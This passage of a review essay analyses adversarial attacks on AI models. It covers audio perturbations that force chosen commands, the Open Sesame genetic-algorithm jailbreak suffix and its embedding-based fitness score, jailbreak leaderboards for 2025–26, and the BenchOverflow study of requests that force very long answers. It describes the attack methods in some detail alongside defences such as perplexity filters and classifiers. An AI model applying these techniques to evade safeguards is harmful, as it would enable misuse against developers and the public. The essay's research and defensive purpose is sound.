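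Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. With full access to Qwen2-Audio, they made it output three chosen commands every time, even at ε = 0.01. However, their sound played alone, while Ziv and colleagues' perturbation had to override someone's speech.

### Playback through the air

Ziv and colleagues added their perturbations to sound files, which is much easier than playing them in a room. The loudspeaker, echoes and the microphone change the sound, and the attacker may not know when the user will start to speak.

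Sadasivan and colleagues played their sounds from a laptop and recorded them on a phone. Sounds optimised only for digital files failed completely. Success rose to 70 per cent when they randomly shifted the sound in time and removed frequency bands during optimisation, so that the attack would work despite such changes. It reached 100 per cent when they also added random noise. These rates come from ten runs of the model on the recorded sound, so they don't measure how often the attack would work in other rooms or with other devices.

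Ziv and colleagues did not prepare their perturbations this way, so the perturbations would probably fail when played in a room. An encoder-only attack could include the same preparation.

Changing the sample rate of the recorded sounds by 20 per cent stopped the attack, and so did compressing them with the neural codec EnCodec. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about these defences could prepare for them too.

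### Products built on public encoders

If a company builds its product on a public encoder, attackers can practise on that part of the product. They can run the whole search on their own computers, so query limits and software that checks for suspicious series of queries won't interrupt it.

How well an attack transfers between models depends on how similar their encoders are. Mei and colleagues found almost the same average damage on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, 77.1 and 77.3 per cent, as one would expect if the damage occurs before the language model is involved. Attacks transfer poorly between different encoders. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take in both sound and video. Targeting the audio encoder of VideoLLaMA2 changed 89 per cent of its correct answers on one benchmark, more than any other single objective they tried. The same perturbations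 had a weaker effect on the embeddings of other encoders. By the paper's own measure, the added noise had about one and a half times the energy of the original sound, so the attack was not subtle. The published version adds tests with simulated room acoustics, and the attacks remained effective, but Hussain and colleagues still describe transfer across models and encoders as limited.

Many products fall between these cases because their developers retrain the public encoder, so an attacker has the original but not the retrained copy. *FDA* (2019) tested this with a captioning system built on a public image classifier, and found that adversarial images made with the original classifier also disrupted the captions. This suggests that such products could be vulnerable, but the attack was untargeted and the network was of an older kind. Neither Lapid and Sipper nor Ziv and colleagues tried one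 perturbation on several products built from the same public encoder, which would be the most important test of their warnings about shared encoders.

Ziv and colleagues recommend defences at the encoder, such as randomising how it extracts features, watching for unusual embeddings and training it on adversarial examples, but they test none of them. Some evidence suggests that hardening an encoder can help. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) reports that its defence raised average accuracy under attack from 22 to 78 per cent on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images. That result was for image classification, so it is unclear whether the gain would extend to captions or speech.

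Developers can also limit what a misheard command can do. For example, a door lock that requires a code would still require it after a forged command. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests left out dedicated wake-word detectors and password checks for sending money.

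## Evolving text that defeats a chat model's refusals

Open Sesame (September 2023) targets a chat model's refusals, which can still block an attacker who has tricked the model into mishearing a request. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer one anyway. At the time, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand and improved them by trial and error. Lapid and colleagues presented their automated attack at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. To their knowledge, it was the first automated jailbreak attack that was both universal and black-box.

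### Scoring a reply from its text

The attack adds a suffix of 20, 40 or 60 tokens to the user's unchanged request. A genetic algorithm evolves the suffix from random tokens to find one string that works on many requests.

The hard part is the score. Two months earlier, Andy Zou and colleagues had published a white-box attack that also adds a suffix. For a request x, a suffix s and a compliant opening y, along the lines of "Sure, here is", it minimizes

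−log p(y | x, s),

where p is the probability that the model starts its reply with y. This loss shows progress long before the reply changes. If a new suffix raises p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the loss falls from 9.2 to 6.9, even though the model would still refuse almost every time.

An attacker who sees only text can't read p, so Lapid and colleagues compare embeddings instead. If r(x, s) is the reply and E is a public embedding model, the score is

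fitness(s) = −average over requests x of cos(E(r(x, s)), E(y)).

If a suffix gets similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 on three requests, its fitness is −0.5. Raising the third similarity to 0.5 would change the fitness to −0.6, which is better. A reply that complies in slightly different words earns partial credit, so the search can improve suffixes gradually. But if a change to the suffix leaves the refusals word for word the same, the fitness does not change, whereas the white-box loss might.

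The score is also noisy. The pseudocode scores each candidate suffix on its own random sample of 50 requests, so a suffix can win a tournament because its sample was easier.

### Results on two small models

The requests came from Zou and colleagues' public collection of 520 harmful instructions. Lapid and colleagues used 70 per cent of them for the search and kept the remaining 156 for testing, then averaged the results over two random splits. They attacked two open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B, each with 7 billion parameters. Meta had used human feedback to train Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests. Vicuna-7B is a version of Llama fine-tuned on about 125,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared online.

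With the best of three embedding models, the suffixes succeeded on average on 95.5 per cent of test requests for Vicuna and 98.7 per cent for Llama 2, compared with 0.6 and 16.3 per cent without a suffix. The choice of embedding model hardly mattered, as the other two came within 1.5 percentage points, or about two test requests.

Extra queries also made little difference. A population of 30 used three times as many queries as a population of 10, but averaged over all embedding models and suffix lengths, the smaller population succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time on Vicuna and the larger one 94.7 per cent. On Llama 2, the figures were 98.2 and 98.5 per cent. Either the search had stopped improving long before it used up its queries, or little searching was needed to begin with.

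In the 2024 journal version, Lapid and colleagues argue that a good suffix takes more than adding random tokens, because their success rates vary. That is plausible, but the variation alone doesn't measure how much the evolution added. A test with purely random suffixes would help to settle this, but there is none. The case for evolution in QuEry Attack has a similar gap.

Lapid and colleagues also tried the finished suffixes on larger models without further search. The suffixes succeeded on 72 to 87 per cent of requests for Vicuna-13B and 86 to 98 per cent for Llama 2 13B. It is odd that suffixes evolved on Vicuna-7B worked better on Llama 2 13B than on Vicuna-13B, because a suffix that exploited one model's quirks should work best on that model's closest relative. Something common to all the tests may explain part of the suffixes' success.

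### What counted as a success

One possible explanation is an instruction that Lapid and colleagues included with each request. It told the model to begin with the compliant opening if it knew the answer, and with a phrase such as "No, I don't" if it did not. The suffix therefore only had to tip the model towards one of two prescribed openings, and the instruction did not mention whether the request was acceptable. The paper does not specify whether the tests without a suffix included the same instruction. The suffix accounts for the whole jump from 0.6 to 95.5 per cent on Vicuna only if they did; otherwise, some of it is due to the instruction.

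The attack counted as successful when the reply contained the exact opening and none of five listed refusal phrases. Nobody checked whether the rest of the reply was harmful, or even relevant, and some of the group's published examples would fail such a check. One reply to a request about a serious crime turns into advice on controlling insect pests. A request for an app that encourages reckless driving produced a proposal for what looks like an ordinary racing game. Other replies begin to comply, but the excerpts are too short to show whether the answers were useful.

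The criterion can also miss harmful answers, because it counts any with a different opening as failures. This could make the rates without an attack too low. The search rewards similarity to the same opening the test checks for, so the success rate mostly measures how well the attack controls the start of a reply.

Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* describes award-winning research that traces several different jailbreaks to one weakness, "shallow safety alignment". According to this explanation, safety training mainly shapes the first few words of a reply, so a model that has started to comply tends to continue. If so, an attacker who controls the opening can often control the rest, though how often has to be measured.

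The test requests were also less independent of the search than a 70/30 split suggests. The collection contains near-copies, such as two published examples that ask for the same plan in almost the same words. A random split can put one of them in the search set and the other in the test set.

### Reviews and later evidence

*Applied Sciences* accepted the paper three weeks after submission and published the reviews. One reviewer thought a universal jailbreak might be too ambitious because language models' training data vary so much. The reviewer asked why results from these two models would generalize and wanted instructions for applying the method to a new model. Lapid and colleagues replied that their method is generic and that "any LLM" will easily do. The reviewer also suggested measuring the severity of the outputs, but the revised paper only describes the existing phrase check. Neither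 reviewer asked for a random-search control.

The journal version of the paper gives a reason to doubt that the attack would work on every model. Lapid and colleagues left out commercial systems such as ChatGPT because their developers had invested heavily in making them resistant, and even white-box attacks scored low against them. They add that this resistance might not last. They also declined to compare Open Sesame with Zou and colleagues' attack because a black-box attacker has a much harder task. The difference in access is real, but a comparison on the same two models would have shown how much the lack of access weakens an attack.

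Later results on related models are much weaker. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (2024), a competition report, describes Llama 2 7B as difficult to break with various jailbreak methods and reports no breakthrough from using suffixes learned on it against the 13-billion-parameter version. These results fit poorly with Open Sesame's transfer rates and with Lapid and colleagues' remark that Llama models seem less robust than Vicuna.

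In the closest thing to a replication, *GAS-Leak-LLM*, Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search with fewer queries on a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. Their success rate never exceeded 20 per cent, compared with 6 per cent without a suffix. This does not refute the original figures, because the model and the test of success were different, but it suggests that rates above 95 per cent depend heavily on the set-up.

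### Lapid's conclusions about safety training

In the workshop version, Lapid and colleagues conclude that robust alignment remains a major challenge despite training with human feedback and adversarial training. (Alignment means making a model behave as people intend, and here mostly refers to safety training.) They call for a "paradigm shift" towards models that are ethically sound as well as powerful. They make several general proposals, none of which they tested: removing harmful biases from training data, improving adversarial training, exploring new regularisation techniques (which discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely), and increasing cooperation between researchers, developers and policymakers.

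In the ethics appendix of the journal version, Lapid and colleagues expect developers to fix the printed examples but question whether anyone can fix the underlying problem. They also ask whether attacks like theirs should limit where people use language models, and expect the risks to grow as more systems act on a model's output without a person in between. These concerns are reasonable, but an experiment on two small models from 2023 can't show that the problem has no solution.

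Lapid has since worked on controlling models as well as attacking them. A 2026 workshop paper he co-wrote describes controlling a language model's safety-related behaviour by adjusting its internal activations while it runs.

Lapid and colleagues also concede a practical weakness of Open Sesame. The suffixes are nonsense, so another language model could spot them, or a filter could measure their perplexity. For a text of n tokens, this is

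exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the typical probability is 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it is 1 in 5,000, as it might be for a jumble of unrelated word fragments, the perplexity is 5,000. A filter can reject anything above a threshold, although a low threshold would also catch some unusual but innocent text, such as code or a mixture of languages.

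Lapid and colleagues did not test their suffixes against a perplexity filter, and Anifer and colleagues cite later work in which readable prompts got past such filters. Lapid and colleagues also suggest making models more sensitive to long prompts, but this looks less promising because their 20-token suffixes worked at least as well as their 60-token ones.

### Safeguards in 2025 and 2026

Open Sesame assumes that training with human feedback is the main defence, but acknowledges that filters and other measures could change the outcome. The leading developers no longer rely on training alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a combination of model alignment, safeguards that block content, and monitoring. Some of these safeguards are classifiers, separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain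 attacks in simulations* (2026), testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them.

Such layers would make a search like Open Sesame harder. If a classifier replaced every harmful answer with the same refusal, the fitness score would be little help in identifying which suffixes had come close to working. A monitoring system would also have a good chance of noticing 50,000 or more harmful requests.

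Jailbreaks are still possible despite these layers. AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to 7 hours according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). Davies, who works at AISI, attributes the gains to engineering effort. More capable models were not reliably safer, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. He also found models with public weights about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. This is probably partly because a developer can't keep a filter in front of a model that other people run on their own computers.

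Protection also varies greatly between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates the cost of reliably getting four models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of FAR.AI's attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

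A model that withstands one set of attacks may still fail against others. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak later made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, and an alleged narrower one led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

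The newest figures are lower still, but unlike the earlier ones, they measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance at 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If attempts were independent, a rate of 1.4 per cent would give an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may suspend the account first, so the single-attempt rate alone can't show how well a model would resist a persistent attacker.

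### Ordinary requests with very long answers

Lapid's later work on chat models includes a problem that requires no jailbreak. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) studied plain requests that lead to extremely long answers. Long answers take computing time and cost money, so many such requests could raise a company's bill or slow the service for other users. All three worked at DeepKeep.

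They defined nine types of request and had GPT-4o write examples of each. Some ask for a huge number of items, such as 1,200 trivia questions. Others ask for a poem with no end, the full text of an old book or a story told through role-play. They ran 100 prompts of each type four times on nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and capped every answer at 5,000 tokens. For comparison, they used 100 ordinary prompts from a public collection of conversations.

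All nine models wrote longer answers to the test prompts than to the ordinary ones. Answers reached the limit most often when the prompt asked for a stated, very large amount of text, or for something that uses many tokens for little visible text, such as thousands of numbers written out in words. Because the limit cut those answers off, their full length is unknown. Some long answers are arguably not failures, since a model that writes 1,200 trivia questions on request has done what the user asked, even if the operator would rather not pay for them.

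Refusals did not reliably keep answers short. GPT-5 refused 10 per cent of the requests for answers of a stated length and Qwen3-4B refused 82 per cent, but both sometimes declined and then wrote nearly 5,000 tokens. Feiglin and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain why some models refuse more than others. They did not test this, and the developers of the closed models publish too little about their training for outsiders to check.

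As a simple defence, the group added a sentence asking for a concise and precise answer. This shortened the answers to most types of test prompt but did little against the token-heavy ones. It also affected answers to ordinary questions, and another language model judged whether those were still complete.

| Model | Average tokens: without → with reminder | Full answers: without → with reminder |
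|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93.2% → 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90.2% → 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93.2% → 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 465 → 150 | 62.5% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 → 152 | 85.8% → 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 → 70 | 78.2% → 32.8% |

Only GPT-5 kept its quality, and it also shortened its answers least. Its measured length probably includes hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's interface bills as output and a request for a concise answer may not shorten much. With the other models, most of the lost full answers became partial ones, so users would still get a reply, but often an incomplete one. That is a large loss of quality from adding a reminder to every message, since ordinary prompts rarely produced very long answers. An operator could add the reminder only to requests that call for unusual length, but Feiglin and colleagues did not test this.
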